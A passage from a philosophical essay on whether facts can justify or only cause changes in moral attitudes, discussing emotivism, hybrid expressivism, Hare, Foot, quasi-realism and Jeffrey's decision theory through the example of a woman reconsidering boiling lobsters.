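It is sometimes unclear whether the belief behind an emotion is purely factual. "He mocked me", for example, is partly a complaint. Price noticed the same difficulty in "A has taken B's watch". If we learn that A took his own watch, we stop disapproving, but on an emotivist account this correction is not purely factual, because calling it B's watch means saying that B has a right to use it, and that already expresses an attitude. Price tried to restate the sentence neutrally, as a report that A moved a watch and B lost the power to use it, but he wasn't sure that he had succeeded. After all, B might have had that power for years without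 owning the watch. For emotivists, then, some of the seemingly factual beliefs that change an approval may themselves contain approvals.

### Learning where an attitude came from

The beliefs in these cases are about the thing a person approves or disapproves of, but a belief about the attitude itself can also change that attitude. Suppose a man has always disliked his neighbour. He learns from an old letter that his father once quarrelled with the neighbour about a fence, and that he himself picked up the dislike at the dinner table as a small boy. He may well begin to like the neighbour better, even though he has learned nothing new about the neighbour's character.

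It isn't obvious why he should. A woman who learns that she loves the sea because of childhood holidays doesn't usually love it any less. One explanation is that the man had assumed he disliked his neighbour because of things the neighbour had done, and the letter shows that this was false. His case would then resemble the furious speaker's. Another is that he doesn't want attitudes that carry on other people's quarrels, and he has learned that his dislike is one. Stevenson's view allows for this, since he thought people have attitudes toward their own attitudes and sometimes wish they had checked one before it took hold.

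Either way, the discovery affects the man's attitude through something else he believes or cares about. This may be why learning where an attitude came from affects some people more than others. If Mara found out that a headache, not the experiments, had turned her against boiling lobsters, she might drop her objection, or she might look at the experiments again and decide to keep it.

### Settling a conflict

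People often favour and oppose the same thing. Stevenson called such a person half approving and half disapproving, and argued in 1950 that the conflict practically forces them to think. They go over what they know and try to find out more, because a new belief may strengthen one of the attitudes or weaken the other. By connecting the thought of X with the thought of Y, a belief also connects the person's attitudes to X and Y. Stevenson thought that without such beliefs each attitude would be isolated from the rest, and the result would be chaos rather than conflict.

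A woman whose elderly father lives alone wants him to live as he likes, and she also wants him to be safe. These wishes conflict only because she believes that living alone is dangerous for him. If she learns that he has fallen three times without telling anyone, she will probably put his safety first. But if she learns that a neighbour looks in every morning and that the stairs are less steep than she remembered, the conflict may disappear, with both wishes as strong as before. Stevenson mostly describes beliefs that strengthen one of the conflicting wishes. Beliefs that remove the conflict seem just as common and are usually more welcome.

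He stressed that somebody in her position needs to know about stairs and broken hips, and isn't trying to find out how she feels. In other cases the relevant beliefs might come from economics or physics. He thought such reflection would nearly always lead to a decision, because a person's attitudes are so unlikely to balance exactly. This may be too hopeful, since people who can't decide often lean strongly one way one day and the other way the next.

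Beliefs about oneself can be intermediaries too. Allan cites Stevenson's example of a conscript who discovers that he is afraid of being killed and decides to suppress his fear because he is ashamed of being afraid.

### Beliefs in, attitudes out

Simon Blackburn has a general picture that covers most of these cases. In *Ruling Passions* (1998) he compares a person who makes moral judgements to a device that takes in certain inputs and delivers certain outputs. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complancency*, explain that the inputs are states such as beliefs and perceptions, and that the outputs are attitudes, moral judgements among them. If *S* is someone's moral sensibility, *b* is what they believe about a case, and *a* is their attitude to it, then

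*a* = *S*(*b*).

Blackburn warns that *S* doesn't mechanically turn certain beliefs into certain reactions. Many background states come in between, including more general goals. In one of his examples, a boarding-school bully teases Jimmy, a shy new boy. Most people go from "Jimmy frightens easily" to "teasing Jimmy is wrong" because they already want shy people not to be teased and people in general not to suffer.

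On this picture, an attitude can change because the belief behind it changes or because the sensibility does. Suppose the bully thinks Jimmy enjoys the teasing, and is then told that Jimmy lies awake dreading the next day. If the bully wants people not to suffer, he will probably want to stop. His belief has changed from *b* to *b*′, and the same sensibility has given a new output, *S*(*b*′). But if he doesn't care whether people suffer, he will accept the news and go on teasing. To change his attitude, we would have to replace *S* with a function *S*′ that gives a different output for the same belief. Hume's Nero changed in this second way, though for the worse, when flattery and habit altered what he felt about a murder but not what he knew.

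One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the person returning to the old belief. If Mara then approved of boiling lobsters again, her sensibility had probably stayed the same, but if she still disapproved, it may have changed. This test isn't decisive, since she may have picked up other beliefs about lobsters in the meantime.

A sensibility also includes habits of attention. Blackburn compares a good person to a skilled sportsman, who has learned which features of an approaching ball to respond to and which to ignore. If his response is wrong, he may have to practise a different one. The lobster experiments could train Mara in the same way. At first she has one new belief about lobsters. A year later she may notice the crabs in restaurant tanks, which she used to walk past, and by then it is hard to say whether she has new inputs or a new function.

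Gauthier (2018), in *Values, Virtue, and the Ethical Sportsman*, objects that the sportsman trains only because he already wants to play well. Since training needs a standard, Gauthier concludes that values must come before emotional responses and that people choose their values deliberately. He seems right about the standard. But wanting to play well is itself an attitude, so Blackburn can say that one part of a sensibility guides the retraining of another. The bully, for example, might want to be a decent person and train his reactions to match.

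This reply doesn't help if the bully has no such wish. According to Ross and Turner, Blackburn holds that general moral goals come from culture and to some extent from physiology, and that culture can reshape them. So the bully could still change, but through a different upbringing or different company rather than through evidence.

### Whether evidence reaches basic attitudes

Evidence can change derived attitudes because, by definition, they depend on beliefs. It is less clear whether evidence can change a basic attitude, which does not depend on beliefs.

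Hume thought that reasoning, at least, can't change what a person wants for its own sake. If you ask a man why he exercises, he says that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he says that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give any further reason. Such explanations have to end with something a person wants for its own sake. Reasoning works by connecting one thing with something else the person cares about, and if the man doesn't hate pain because of any such connection, evidence can't change his attitude by disproving one. In the *Treatise*, Hume concluded that it wouldn't be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger.

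This can seem false because people often feel that a fact alone has changed their attitude. Hume's explanation was that some desires, such as benevolence, are so calm that people notice them only by their effects and mistake them for reason. Mara may think that the tail flips alone changed her mind, when she has had a mild, constant aversion to suffering since childhood. Hume could also grant that events change basic attitudes without any reasoning, as when Nero lost his humanity.

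In the Gifford Lectures, Price describes a case that is harder for Hume. An Englishman of the early sixteenth century grows up in a remote valley in Cumberland, where there are no heretics, and his family teaches him to approve of burning them. Then he sees a burning in London. He doesn't doubt that the victim is a heretic and had a fair trial, but he finds what he sees abominable and gives up the principle. Price compares this to meeting a grey crow after asserting that all crows are black. The burning makes the principle unacceptable to the man, but it doesn't show the principle to be false, since on the account Price is considering it was neither true nor false. The man had used the word "burning" without fully realising what it stood for, though he hadn't exactly been wrong about what happens to heretics.

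Hume could answer that the man had always hated suffering, and that seeing the fire brought this hatred into conflict with his principle. That is probably what happened. The answer is less convincing for Price's other example, in which someone regards people who forgive their enemies as harmless lunatics until he gets to know one and gradually comes to find him splendid. We can always suppose that some earlier attitude, perhaps a love of kindness, led to the change, but the only evidence for that attitude may be the admiration we are using it to explain.

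Price's own view also has a weakness. He says that when a general attitude clashes with a reaction to a particular case, we must give up the general attitude. But a medical student who is sick with horror at her first operation shouldn't turn against surgery, and should probably watch a few more operations instead.

Richard Brandt proposed something like this as a test of desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, without relying on evaluative language, other people's prestige, or rewards and punishments. Brandt called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive it. He meant the test to apply to things people want for their own sake, because he thought that many of these desires come from conditioning and that a person can sometimes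 undo them in the same way. For example, a man might have hated dogs since one bit him when he was four, and knowing that few dogs bite has made no difference. According to Brandt, repeatedly bringing that fact vividly to mind might make a difference. Brandt was especially suspicious of desires and aversions that children absorb from their parents without any experience of their objects, like the dislike of the neighbour.

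If this works, evidence can change some basic attitudes, though it takes repetition as well as belief. But repetition has effects of its own. An executioner who attends a hundred burnings may stop minding them, and it would be strange to conclude that his first horror was irrational. Brandt could reply that thinking about facts is different from getting used to a sight. However, David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in different ways, for instance in words or in pictures, and may affect a person differently as a result. There may then be no single answer to whether a desire would survive repeated thought about the facts. Brandt's test also counts any desire that is too deep to change as rational, which could include the man's hatred of dogs.

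Peter Railton gave a more optimistic answer in "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014). The title plays on a 2001 paper by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had argued that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people usually reason afterwards to justify them. Railton accepts that moral judgement relies heavily on intuition, but he argues that the affective system behind intuition, which produces feelings such as liking and unease, learns from experience. It forms expectations about how good or bad things will be, and adjusts them when events turn out differently. The person's feelings change accordingly, often before they could say why.

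Suppose a woman likes a charming new colleague from the day they meet. Over several months he forgets two promises and takes credit for a piece of her work, and she finds that she has cooled toward him. Her feelings changed in response to how he behaved, unlike a change caused by a headache. But she didn't infer her new attitude from a general dislike of unreliable people, and at first she might be unable to explain it. Sinhababu claims that reasoning can change a desire only if one of its premises is a desire. That doesn't rule out this case, because she didn't reason from premises.

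The main objection is that a system can learn only if it has a standard for which outcomes are good and which are bad. The broken promises changed the woman's feelings because she minded being let down. If she had enjoyed it, the same events would have made her like him more. She may have learned to mind it from earlier experience, but that learning would have needed a standard too. This seems to lead back eventually to things like pain, which people don't have to learn to dislike. Hume's questions about exercise ended at a similar point.

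Even so, on Railton's account evidence can change more of our basic attitudes. The woman's first liking for her colleague was basic by the definition used here, because she didn't hold it on account of another attitude and a belief, yet experience changed it. Mara's disapproval of causing pain might have a similar history. Perhaps she hit another child when she was three, saw him cry, and felt terrible. Experience would then have taught her to disapprove of hurting others, but only because seeing someone cry already upset her.

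## Whether facts support an approval or only cause it

If Railton is right, evidence can change even a basic attitude. But a defender of the mere-attitude reading can accept this and deny that the evidence supports the new attitude. He can say the same about derived attitudes, such as Mara's disapproval of boiling lobsters. The argument goes like this:

1. A fact never entails an attitude or makes one probable.
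2. A fact that neither entails an attitude nor makes it probable can only cause it.
3. As far as justification goes, no cause of an attitude is better than any other, so a fact that only causes a change is on a par with a stirring speech or a drug.

It follows that evidence never justifies a change of evaluation.

If Mara signs a petition against boiling lobsters, her signature makes it probable that she disapproves of the practice, but it doesn't support her disapproval. Evidence supports a belief by making it more likely that the belief is true. According to non-cognitivists, disapproval isn't true or false, so evidence can't support it in that way.

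Stevenson accepted much of this. In his 1950 essay on the emotive conception of ethics, he wrote that a person's reasons don't entail an expression of approval or make it probable, and that descriptive statements can only be causally related to it. But he still called them reasons, because they help to determine whether the person keeps the judgement, qualifies it or gives it up. The philosopher Brand Blanshard thought this was not enough, and complained in his Gifford Lectures that emotivists allow reasons for the descriptive part of a value judgement but not for the emotive part.

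There must be something wrong with the argument, because if it were sound, nobody would ever have a good reason to change a plan. A forecast of storms doesn't entail a family's decision to cancel their picnic, and it makes the decision probable only in the sense that we can now predict it. Yet hardly anyone would equate the forecast with a drug that made the family lose interest in picnics.

### A judgement with a belief inside it

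One way to resist the argument is to adopt hybrid expressivism, which says that an evaluative judgement combines approval or disapproval of things of some kind with a belief that a particular thing is of that kind. Michael Ridge proposed a version in 2006, in a passage that Schroeder quotes in *finagling frege* (2007). On his version, someone who says there is moral reason not to eat meat expresses approval of actions insofar as they have a certain property, and a belief that not eating meat has that property. The speaker may not have a very clear idea of what the property is.

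Suppose the property in Mara's case is causing needless pain. She disapproves of actions that have it, and she used to believe that boiling lobsters didn't. The experiments made it more probable, in the ordinary sense, that boiling lobsters does cause such pain. They therefore supported the factual half of her new judgement and counted against the factual half of her old one, while her disapproval of causing needless pain stayed the same.

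Ridge later replaced the single property with a set of standards. In *Expressivism and Collectives*, Ridge (2018) says that a person making a normative judgement has a "normative perspective", which consists of stable intentions to reject some standards for deciding what to do and to act only as the remaining standards allow. Judging that the United States ought to adopt a gas tax means having such a perspective and believing that every standard it doesn't rule out would require the tax. This account fits Mara even if she has no complete moral theory. She only needs to have rejected standards that permit needless pain, and to conclude from the experiments that all the remaining standards forbid boiling lobsters.

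Hybrid expressivism less clearly explains why Mara is rationally required to draw that conclusion. On the 2006 version, the belief in each moral judgement is about "that property", meaning whichever property the attitude in the same judgement picks out. Ridge holds that the attitude is the same every time, so the property is too. Schroeder replies that this only guarantees that the reasoning won't lead from truths to a falsehood. Lois Lane believes that Superman flies, and that if Clark Kent flies then she is a walrus. Superman is Clark Kent, so her beliefs can't both be true unless she is a walrus. But she isn't irrational to resist the conclusion, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. Mara might similarly fail to realise that two of her judgements concern the same property, especially if she has no clear idea what it is.

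Lenman (2019), in *An Ecumenical Matter?*, argues that the attitude half of the judgement also needs to be consistent. Ridge says that a person can have only one normative perspective at a time, because the perspective is the totality of her relevant policies, but Lenman points out that this totality might be inconsistent. If Mara had a policy of rejecting every standard that permits needless pain and another of rejecting every standard that forbids it, she couldn't use the experiments to work out how her remaining standards apply to lobsters. So the belief half isn't enough on its own, and hybrid expressivists need an account of what makes attitudes consistent.

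Lenman also worries that people with different perspectives will talk past each other. Mara's friend, for example, might reject only the standards that conflict with his grandmother's cooking. When Mara says that boiling lobsters is wrong and he says it isn't, her belief is about what her standards forbid and his is about what his forbid. Both beliefs could be true, and the experiments might support hers without bearing on his. Ridge can still say that the two disagree, because he has a separate account of disagreement based on the advice people would give, but they can't settle that disagreement with evidence about lobsters.

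Hybrid expressivism helps very little with basic approvals. It explains how evidence supports the judgement that boiling is wrong if Mara already disapproves of causing needless pain, but it doesn't explain how evidence could support that disapproval. A defender of the mere-attitude reading can therefore say that facts support the belief part of a judgement but only cause the attitude part. Paul Edwards wanted to include in the meaning of "good" the qualities for which a speaker calls something good, and Blanshard made a similar point by asking whether this was more than a verbal advance on emotivism. It seems more than verbal to observers of moral argument, who spend most of their time on questions like whether lobsters feel pain, but this doesn't rule out the defender's reply.

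### Whether attitudes can break rules

Evidence can support the attitude itself only if facts and attitudes are related by something besides entailment, probability and bare causation. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that consistency provides such a relation. He held that moral judgements are prescriptions, which resemble commands more than descriptions, and he argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that commands have a logic. Someone who accepts "Take all the boxes to the station" and "This is one of the boxes" is committed to "Take this to the station". So facts can entail a command when combined with another command, though not by themselves.

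This shows that the argument's claim about entailment is true only of facts taken alone, and facts alone give little support to beliefs either. A count of tail flips doesn't entail that lobsters feel pain, and it makes that probable only given assumptions about nerves, muscles and drugs.

Hare added a demand that people judge like cases alike. In *Freedom and Reason* he described a man who is thinking of having his debtor imprisoned. The man owes money to someone else, who could do the same to him. If he says he *ought* to imprison his debtor, he commits himself to saying that his own creditor ought to imprison him, and he finds he can't accept this. Hare thought such arguments need facts, logic, inclinations and imagination. The facts help the man see which attitudes he can hold together, though they don't entail any attitude.

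Suppose Mara condemns dropping live mice into boiling water because it hurts them, but approves of doing the same to lobsters. While she believes that lobsters feel nothing, she can point to a difference between the two cases. After reading about the experiments, she can't, and she has to find another difference or change one of her judgements. If she does neither, she has made a mistake. By contrast, if a drug fails to change her attitude, she has made no mistake in her thinking. So facts seem able to do more than cause attitudes.

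But Hare's demand doesn't determine which judgement Mara should change. She could meet it by starting to approve of boiling mice. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) says that the demand is a thesis of logic from which nothing substantially moral follows. He admitted that it couldn't change the mind of a fanatical Nazi who sincerely agreed that he too should die if he turned out to be Jewish.

It is also hard to say why breaking the rule is a fault. Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, and inconsistent plans can't all succeed. But a world in which people boil lobsters and spare mice is possible, and it would satisfy both of Mara's attitudes. Hare held that the rule comes from the meaning of "ought", and that someone who won't apply a judgement to like cases isn't making a moral judgement. If so, Mara could escape the rule by saying that she just happens to mind about mice. That would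 be odd after years of calling cruelty wrong, but it wouldn't be illogical.

It also matters which cases count as alike. Lobsters have ten legs and mice have four. Mara could, without any logical error, adopt a principle that protects only animals with fewer than six legs and apply it consistently.

Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, attacked the idea that people can choose their principles this freely. She argued that anyone who uses moral terms must follow the rules for their use, including those about what counts as evidence for a moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* explains that, on her view, moral terms are governed by public criteria that an individual speaker can't stipulate. In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), she imagined someone who says that clasping the hands three times in an hour is a good action. Without some special background, such as a religious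 ritual or a medical treatment, we wouldn't know what this person meant. We would suspect that he didn't understand the word "good", much as we would suspect that he didn't understand "heavy" if he applied it to the number seven and couldn't explain further.

If Foot is right, the fact that boiling hurts lobsters is evidence that boiling them is wrong, whether or not Mara's friend responds to that fact. On her view, he can say that something else outweighs the pain, but if he says that pain has nothing to do with whether an action is wrong, he is misusing the word "wrong".

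This is plausible about pain in general, but public criteria may not settle whose pain matters. Many competent English speakers have thought that the suffering of animals or foreigners had no bearing on what was wrong. Foot's view also applies more directly to judgements than to attitudes. The friend might agree that boiling lobsters is wrong by the public criteria, but say he doesn't care what is wrong. Emotivists would say that he hasn't really made a moral judgement, and is using "wrong" to report what other people condemn.

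### Reasons, drugs and the man who feared for his club

Even if every reason worked only as a cause, reasons could still differ from other causes. Stevenson distinguished reasons from persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined a reason in 1944 as any statement about a matter of fact that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. Persuasion works by other means, such as repetition, metaphor or tone of voice. Saying that Jones did the right thing because he did his duty gives no such reason, since it only repeats the praise in other words. The lobster experiments changed Mara's attitude by changing her beliefs, whereas a drug could have changed it regardless of what she believed.

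But this distinction classifies reasons by how they work, not by whether they are good. A lie or an irrelevant truth can be a reason by Stevenson's definition, and he said that a reason need not be "valid".

In 1950, Richard Brandt imagined a man who comes to disapprove of socialised medicine because he realises that speaking in its favour would get him thrown out of his favourite club. The man's attitude has changed because of a belief that may well be true. According to Brandt, the emotive theory makes this consideration as ethically relevant as any other, but ordinary people would say that it isn't relevant at all.

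W. D. Falk made a related objection in "Goading and Guiding" (*Mind*, 1953). We can goad people into an attitude by using whatever works on them, or guide them by showing them considerations and leaving them to judge for themselves. Falk thought that emotivists had lost sight of this difference. The difference doesn't match Stevenson's distinction between reasons and persuasion. A club secretary who warns the man that he will lose his membership states a fact to goad him. Someone who movingly describes the lives of the poor uses persuasion in Stevenson's sense, but may be guiding a listener who had never really taken in what poverty is like.

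Requiring a reason to be about the object of the attitude would not repair Stevenson's definition. It would rule out the threat of expulsion, which is about the man's club and not about socialised medicine. But it would still let in "lobsters have ten legs", because that is about lobsters. It would also rule out what may have been a good reason for the man who traced his dislike of a neighbour back to his father to reconsider that dislike, since the reason wasn't about the neighbour.

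Beliefs raise a similar problem, because a person might be offered money to believe that the earth is flat. The money's irrelevance is easier to explain, since it isn't evidence that the earth is flat. Without an equivalent of truth for attitudes, non-cognitivists need another way to explain why the club is irrelevant.

### Stevenson's reply

Stevenson replied that calling a reason relevant is itself an evaluation. When we call the threat from the club irrelevant, we mean that it *ought* not to influence the man's judgement. Stevenson presumably agreed that it ought not. But he saw his job as explaining what people do when they argue about ethics, and said that in that role he was not taking sides in their arguments.

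Stevenson developed the idea in a 1962 lecture on relativism. In his example, two men are arguing about a steeply progressive income tax. One says it would be good because it would fall mostly on the rich and take some of the burden off the poor. The other agrees that it would have this effect, but thinks this counts against the tax because the rich already pay so much. They disagree about what this fact justifies. Stevenson thought this disagreement was just part of their argument about who should pay.

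Stevenson tested the idea on other cases. A man who has taken a bribe says that he did nothing wrong, because many of his associates took bribes too. If we reply that this is no justification, we are saying that taking a bribe is no less wrong when others do it. A philosopher may say that the only sufficient reason for calling something good is that it leads to the general happiness. Anyone who says this is a utilitarian, though it sounds like a neutral claim about method. When a pacifist says that we should avoid war even at the cost of our freedom, because an atomic war would kill millions of innocent people, we may not know whether his reason is good enough. According to Stevenson, we are then trying to decide which of the two evils would be worse.

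So asking whether the experiments justified Mara's disapproval is asking something like "Is it worse to boil an animal if it feels pain?" Most of us would say yes. Stevenson insisted that this answer isn't a prediction about what would influence people. If "this fact justifies that judgement" meant that the fact would influence certain people, the two men arguing about the tax might both be right, because they might have different people in mind.

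This is a problem for the mere-attitude reading. If claims about justification are evaluations, then so is the sweeping claim that evidence never justifies a change of evaluation, and by the argument's own standards, facts about logic and psychology can't entail it. The argument depends on the claim that one cause of an attitude is no better than another. Read as an evaluation, that claim means we ought to give an animal's pain no more weight than the effects of a drug, which almost nobody believes, even among people who find the argument convincing.

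### Whether the reply is circular

Stevenson saw that his account might lead to a regress. Suppose we refuse to make any value judgement until we have reasons that justify it. Saying that certain reasons justify it is a further value judgement, which we would also have to justify first, and so on, so we could never begin. He answered that we need not start by distrusting all our attitudes at once. In ordinary life we begin with attitudes that we trust to some extent, and use reasons to redirect them.

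This seems a fair answer to the regress. We can't justify all of our beliefs at once either, and any proof that logic is reliable has to use some logic. But the man who took the bribe can give the same answer. He trusts his attitudes too, and they lead him to accept a practice if it is common. We disagree with him about whether this is a good reason, and Stevenson's account doesn't provide a standard outside both sets of attitudes that would show who is right.

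The account isn't circular as a description of what people are doing when they call a reason good. It begs the question if it is meant as a proof that would convince someone who shares none of our attitudes, but it is doubtful that any theory can provide such a proof. A more serious gap is that Stevenson says judgements about relevance are evaluations, but says little about what distinguishes them from other evaluations. Thinking that a fact *ought* to influence people seems different from just wanting it to. A lobster seller might want his customers to care only about taste, and privately think that they ought to care about pain.

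It is also unclear whether people who differ over relevance are really disagreeing. Two badminton players each want to win, and both can't, but we wouldn't say they disagree. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, propose that people disagree if they have different attitudes and this difference implies, given a project they share, that at least one of them has reason to change their attitude. On this view, saying that two people disagree is also partly an evaluation. The men arguing about the tax presumably share a project, since they have to live under the same laws. If Mara and her friend share no project that bears on how to treat animals, their difference over lobsters might not count as a disagreement. That is an uncomfortable result, though perhaps any two people who bother to argue about right and wrong share some project.

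### Admitting that one might be mistaken

People say things like "I approve of this, but I may be wrong", which would be odd if facts could only cause attitudes and never support them. Stevenson's 1968 essay "Ethical Fallibility", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, tries to explain how people can say this. A person can admit that her beliefs are fallible by saying that many things she believes may not be so. Stevenson suggested that she can likewise admit that her attitudes are fallible by saying that many things she approves of may not be right. This shows that she is prepared to change her mind, and invites other people to discuss the matter with her instead of listening like disciples.

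One objection is that scientific beliefs can be wrong about the facts, while on Stevenson's view approvals have nothing comparable to be wrong about. An approval would then be like an abstract painting, which has no sitter to compare it with. Stevenson replied that scientists can't look at the facts first and then compare their beliefs with them. They collect as many reasons as they can, and when they admit they may be mistaken, they mean there may be reasons they haven't considered. People can do the same in ethics. Before Mara read about the experiments, which gave her a reason she hadn't considered, she could have said that she approved of boiling lobsters but might be wrong.

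The comparison works less well for an approval that no further reason would ever lead Mara to give up. A scientist can say that a theory might be false even if it fits every observation anyone will ever make, but it is less clear that Mara can say such an approval might be mistaken. Simon Blackburn, who holds a similar view of fallibility, suggested that to worry about being mistaken is to worry that an improvement in one's outlook would change the attitude. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this gives each person an unearned guarantee against some mistakes. If one of Mara's attitudes would survive every change she would count as an improvement, then on Blackburn's account she can't think it is mistaken. But she can think that other people's equally stable attitudes are mistaken. Making an exception for herself seems arrogant, and basic attitudes are the most likely to be this stable.

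### Whether cognitivists do better

Cognitivists avoid the step about entailment and probability, because evidence can make a belief probable. But they still have to explain how a fact about pain supports a belief about wrongness, and the natural explanation relies on Mara's existing belief that causing needless pain is wrong. If facts support a moral belief only through a moral principle the person already holds, the cognitivist's account starts to resemble Hare's, with a principle in place of his prescription. We can then ask what supports the principle.

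One possible answer is that we sometimes observe that things are wrong. Gilbert Harman considered this in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). In his example, you turn a corner and see some young people pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it, and you see at once that this is wrong. Harman compared this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton". The physicist's observation is evidence for protons because the best explanation of it includes a proton passing through the chamber. But we can explain why you thought the act was wrong by mentioning only the burning cat and the moral outlook you grew up with, without assuming that the act really was wrong. Harman concluded that moral observations don't seem to test moral principles the way scientific observations test scientific theories.

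Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed in "Moral Explanations" (1985). He pointed out that people often use moral facts to explain things, as when they say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. It seems true that if Hitler hadn't been depraved, he wouldn't have done it. Similarly, the burning of the cat would have had to be a very different act not to be wrong, and then you probably wouldn't have thought it was wrong. Harman could reply that this relies on moral assumptions about which acts are wrong. Sturgeon answered that the physicist relies on assumptions too, because a vapour trail is evidence of a proton only if you already accept a good deal of physics.

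Sturgeon seems right that needing background principles doesn't make moral evidence peculiar, since the experimenters also needed them to infer pain from tail flips. But Harman's contrast remains. If lobsters feel pain, the pain may help cause their response, and a painkiller that removed it would change the response. If shocking them is wrong, however, we couldn't remove the wrongness while keeping the pain, the current and everything else the same. So it is hard to tell whether the wrongness explains anything or the pain explains it all. A cognitivist who identifies wrongness with some natural property, such as causing needless pain, can say there is no difference between the two explanations. Other cognitivists need a different answer, and many say we know basic moral principles by reflection rather than observation.

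Cognitivists therefore have their own version of the problem of basic approvals. They can say that a basic principle is true, which the early emotivists wouldn't, but it doesn't follow that the lobster experiments, or any others, are evidence for it.

### Earning the right to speak of evidence

Quasi-realists such as Blackburn take "The experiments are evidence that boiling lobsters is wrong" as a moral remark. The speaker endorses a sensibility that responds to news of an animal's pain with disapproval of whatever causes it. Blackburn treats remarks about objectivity similarly. If Mara says that boiling lobsters would be wrong even if nobody minded, she is expressing disapproval of boiling them in that case too, and of letting the question depend on who minds, rather than describing a fact beyond human attitudes. Ridge says that such quasi-realists try to accommodate moral truth, moral knowledge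 and independence from our minds, whereas Ayer had simply rejected ordinary speakers' understanding of themselves.

Blackburn thinks that non-cognitivists have to earn the right to such talk by explaining why people who only had attitudes would want to speak this way. Part of the explanation is that people need to correct their own attitudes, and criticise other people's, in the light of what they learn. They would therefore want a way to say that some facts ought to change an attitude and others, like the threat from the club, ought not.

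The better this works, the harder it is to say how quasi-realists differ from realists. A review of Ridge's *Impassioned Belief* (2014) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that Ridge's account of what moral sentences mean looks just like that of someone who thinks they describe the world. His view differs only in its explanation of why the sentences have those meanings. The reviewer suggests that "quasi-descriptivism" would be a better name for it.

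James Dreier stated the general worry in "Meta-Ethics and the Problem of Creeping Minimalism" (2004). Many quasi-realists are minimalists about truth, meaning they think "It is true that boiling lobsters is wrong" means no more than "Boiling lobsters is wrong". Anyone who accepts the second sentence can then accept the first without taking on any metaphysics. But if this works for "true", it seems to work for "fact", "property" and "belief". A quasi-realist can then say that it is a fact that boiling lobsters is wrong, that wrongness is a property, and that Mara believes boiling lobsters has it. Those claims were supposed to distinguish realists from everyone else.

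Dreier suggested looking for the remaining difference in how each side explains what it is to make a moral judgement. To explain what makes it true that Mara thinks boiling lobsters is wrong, a quasi-realist will mention her disapproval, her plans and how she responds to evidence, but needn't mention wrongness. A realist will say that her thought is about wrongness, and that we can't explain what she thinks without it. On Dreier's suggestion, both can agree that the lobster experiments gave her evidence that boiling is wrong, and still disagree about what state of mind she is in when she accepts that it is.

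## What decision theory says about evidence and desire

Decision theorists assign numbers to how strongly people believe things and how much they want them. We can then say how far Mara's new belief about lobsters ought to change her attitude to boiling them. The philosopher David Lewis also used decision theory to argue that a rational person's desires can't simply match her beliefs about what is good.

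A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, from 0 if she is certain it is false to 1 if she is certain it is true. The desirability of a claim is a number, possibly negative, that measures how much she would welcome the news that it is true. The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization: when a person learns something for certain, she sets her credence in the possibilities it rules out to 0 and scales up her credences in the rest proportionally so that they add up to 1.

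Suppose Mara starts with a credence of 0.1 that boiling hurts lobsters. She thinks the findings she is about to read have a probability of 0.72 if boiling hurts lobsters and 0.02 if it doesn't. So she gives 0.072 to "it hurts, and these are the findings" and 0.018 to "it doesn't hurt, and these are the findings". Once she has read the findings, only those two possibilities are left, and 0.072 is four-fifths of their total, so her credence that boiling hurts lobsters rises to 0.8.

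This takes strong evidence, 36 times as likely if boiling hurts lobsters as if it doesn't. The shock experiment alone is surely weaker, since nociception without pain could explain its results, so we should imagine that Mara has read many other studies too. She may also doubt the newspaper that reported them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. If Mara is 90% sure that the findings are as reported, she gives 90% weight to what she would believe if they were and 10% to what she would believe if they weren't. Her probability that boiling hurts lobsters is then about 0.72.

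### Jeffrey's formula

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey treated the desirability of a claim as an average over the different ways in which it could be true. If *A* is the claim and the cases *S* are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, then

*V*(*A*) = the sum, over the cases *S*, of *P*(*S* given *A*) × *V*(*A* and *S*).

Here *P* stands for credence and *V* for desirability. Let *A* be "the restaurant boils a lobster tonight", and let the two cases be that it hurts the lobster and that it doesn't. Suppose that for Mara boiling with pain is worth −10 and boiling without pain is worth +2, because she likes lobster. Before and after her reading, the desirability of boiling is

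(0.1 × −10) + (0.9 × 2) = 0.8

(0.8 × −10) + (0.2 × 2) = −7.6.

Boiling has gone from mildly attractive to very unattractive, though neither of the two underlying values has changed.

A weak belief can also support quite strong opposition if enough is at stake. This corrects part of H. H. Price's account, on which a reasonable person's disapproval is about as firm as the belief behind it. If leaving the lobster alone is worth 0 to Mara, she will oppose boiling it as soon as her credence that lobsters feel pain passes one in six. At a credence of 0.3, she still thinks that lobsters probably feel nothing, but the expected value of boiling is already −1.6.

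This is a model of how a derived attitude changes. It also gives one sense in which changing an attitude can be rational, even though attitudes are neither true nor false. If Mara's credence in pain rose to 0.8 and she still valued boiling at 0.8, her attitudes would no longer be coherent.

Mara could also make them fit by deciding that boiling with pain is worth +0.5. Jeffrey's formula allows this. Decision theorists usually rule it out by assuming that learning a fact doesn't change how much a person values a completely described outcome. Williams (2010) states this assumption explicitly in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. A defender of the mere-attitude reading can therefore say that the evidence supported only Mara's credence, and that the change in her desire also depends on an assumption about her values. But the defender would still have to explain why someone who accepted the evidence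 and the values but ignored the arithmetic would seem to be making a mistake.

The underlying values may also be averages, so a value that looks basic in one calculation may be derived in a finer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the cases in Jeffrey's formula need not be ultimate outcomes and that we can divide them as finely as we like. Perhaps boiling with pain is worth −10 to Mara because she gives a credence of 0.6 to long pain, worth −16, and 0.4 to brief pain, worth −1. If she then learns that any pain is brief, the −10 becomes −1, and the value of boiling rises from −7.6 to −0.4.

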